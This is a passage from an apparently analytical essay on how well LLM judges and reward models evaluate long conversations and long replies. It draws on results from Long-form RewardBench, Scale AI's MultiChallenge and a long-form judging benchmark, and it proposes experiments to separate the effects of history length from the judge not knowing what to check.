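All these experiments measure how well a model does a task, but a judge works under different conditions. A model that receives the snowball problem one piece at a time may answer after the second message, before the user mentions that snowballs melt. Laban and colleagues found that models made such premature attempts and then relied on them too heavily. A judge reads the transcript after the conversation has ended, so it has all the pieces when it decides and no earlier attempt of its own to rely on.

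Duan and colleagues provide an example of how a model's own mistakes can accumulate. They let Jev choose each action of a customer-service agent, while a language model wrote the messages and filled in the details. The agent completed 66.1% of its tasks, compared with 77.6% when the language model did everything, and the average number of turns was about the same. Some failures began with one wrong action, which led to repeated lookups and retries. A judge's verdict on a finished conversation has no such consequences for its next verdict. (A reward model that picks a reply at every turn, as in the *MUSIC* test, does affect the conversation it will read next.)

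It would therefore be a mistake to expect judges to lose 39% or 36 points. The result when all the pieces came in one message may be a better guide, because many judging prompts paste the whole conversation into a single message, where only a label in the text marks a change of turn. Scalar reward models usually receive the history in the format of a real conversation, so turn boundaries could affect them differently.

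Some of these weaknesses could still affect judges. Laban and colleagues found that models paid too little attention to the middle turns of a conversation, a weakness that does not depend on having written those turns. A judge might also accept an earlier reply's mistaken assumption as fact, just as GPT-4o seems to have been held back by its old attempts even after the user had repeated everything. The experiment does not address whether a model is misled as easily by mistakes that it reads as someone else's.

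Confusion about rejected proposals is the weakness most likely to affect judges, because it also appeared when the whole task was in one message. If the user considers inviting two guests for noodles but decides against it, a judge might still count them and mark down a reply for making too little sauce. This mistake would become more common in long conversations only if they contained more changes of mind.

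The material from Laban and colleagues would suit a direct test of judges. A researcher could sample several final answers to the same divided instruction and use the task's automatic checker to find one correct and one wrong answer, so the labels would not depend on anyone's opinion. The judge would then choose between the two answers twice, once after reading the conversation and once after reading all the pieces in a single message. Adding irrelevant text to both versions would supply the experiment's other two conditions.

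### The length of the candidate replies

A judge's input also grows when the candidate replies are longer, even if the history stays the same. The judge can skip most of a long document in the history, such as a cookbook, but it has to read all of each reply because any sentence may contain the mistake that decides the comparison.

*Long-form RewardBench* includes a controlled test of reply length. A Gemini model wrote replies to 100 instructions at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. One copy of each reply contained an inserted factual error or harmful sentence, and the other contained a similar but harmless sentence in the same place. The judge had to pick the harmless copy.

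GPT-4o was fairly accurate on replies of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally became less accurate as they grew longer. It missed more errors in the middle than at the beginning or end, the same pattern that Duan and colleagues found for evidence in long texts. A scalar Skywork model with 8 billion parameters was affected less by length and detected errors best towards the end. The researchers suggest that this comes from its training, where the two texts in each pair start with the same prompt and differ only later. The test included only one model of each kind, so other scalar models may not share this pattern.

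It is unclear how many errors a long reply contained. The description gives one insertion per 1,000 tokens, which would put eight errors in the longest replies. But the 7,200 pairs equal 2 kinds of error × 100 instructions × 36, and 36 is the sum of the numbers from 1 to 8. That would fit a design in which each pair has one error and an 8,000-token reply appears eight times, with the error in a different place each time. If so, GPT-4o had to find one bad sentence in eight times as much text, and its decline is less surprising than if it had eight errors to find.

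The researchers also trained judges on preference pairs with replies of different lengths. The scalar models did about equally well regardless of the length they were trained on, while the generative judges tended to do better after training on longer replies. Part of the effect of reply length on generative judges may therefore come from the lengths of the replies in their training data.

Reply length does not predict a judge's accuracy when the tasks differ. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* compares judges with experts on several kinds of long text. These are the accuracies of three judges without a rubric or reference answer:

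| Material | Average length in tokens | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions, judged right or wrong | 3,053 | 61.7 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| Creative writing | 3,509 | 59.1 | 58.4 | 52.7 |
| Systematic reviews | 4,764 | 50.6 | 46.1 | 41.1 |
| Research reports, newly collected | 10,131 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 35.5 |
| Research reports, existing set | 18,013 | 59.7 | 59.3 | 47.3 |
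| Scientific surveys, judged on content | 28,758 | 75.2 | 78.5 | 32.9 |

GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are most accurate on the longest texts, while GPT-5.2 is least accurate on them. The rows differ in subject and judging method, and a judge that declares a tie gets credit only if the experts did too, so chance accuracy is not always 50%. The figures show that the task and the judge can affect accuracy more than length does, but they don't rule out that length reduces accuracy.

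When a judge compares whole conversations, the conversations are the candidates, so results for long replies may apply more directly than results for long histories.

### Judges that do not know what to check

A judge may follow a long conversation and still not realise which detail matters. Scale AI's *MultiChallenge*, a set of multi-turn conversations that are difficult for chatbots, provides evidence of this. Some items test whether a model keeps to an instruction from the first turn, and others test whether it connects details the user mentioned earlier. In one conversation, the user ends by asking for dessert recipes, and a good reply has to avoid nuts because of something mentioned earlier.

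Scale AI first gave LLM judges the full conversation and asked them to evaluate the final reply. The judges agreed with experienced human raters only 36% of the time. For each item, a person then wrote a yes-or-no question that a judge could answer from the final reply alone, such as whether any recipe in the reply contains nuts. With these questions, agreement rose to 93%.

If 36% is the share of verdicts that match the human raters', it is below the 50% that coin flips would average on pass/fail verdicts. The way Scale AI chose the conversations may explain this. It kept only those in which at least three of six leading models failed, and it suspects that models that fail on a conversation are also poor judges of replies to it. If 70 of 100 replies overlook the nuts, and the judge also overlooks them and passes all 100, it will agree with the human raters on only 30. Judges working without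 the questions would probably do better on conversations that weren't selected for difficulty.

The selection also tends to raise the 93% figure, because Scale AI left out items whose question was too hard for current models. Even so, in February 2026 it revised the questions for 54 tasks, partly to make the judge more accurate.

The improvement could come from giving the judge a specific question to check, from removing the rest of the conversation, or both. Providing the question along with the full conversation would help separate these causes. If agreement stayed near 93%, the judges' main problem would be identifying what to check, whereas if it fell most of the way back to 36%, the problem would be the long history. Subramanian's checklists helped weak judges on short prompts, which suggests that specifying what to check accounts for at least some of the gain.

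General criteria help less reliably than a question written for one item. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, rubrics raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on the existing set of research reports from 47.3% to 71.0%, but lowered it on the content of scientific surveys from 32.9% to 20.3%. GLM-5.1's accuracy rose from 59.7% to 70.7% on the reports and fell from 75.2% to 65.5% on the surveys. Reference answers greatly improved accuracy where solutions were either right or wrong, raising DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 59.8% to 89.2%.

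The experiment with tokens and turns could also test this explanation. A researcher would run all four conditions twice with the history left in place, once as described and once with the question "Does the sauce contain peanuts?" added to the prompt. If the judge did equally well in all four conditions with the question added, its losses without the question would have come from failing to identify the allergy as relevant. Any remaining loss would have to come from the added tokens or turns, since the prompt would already specify what to check.
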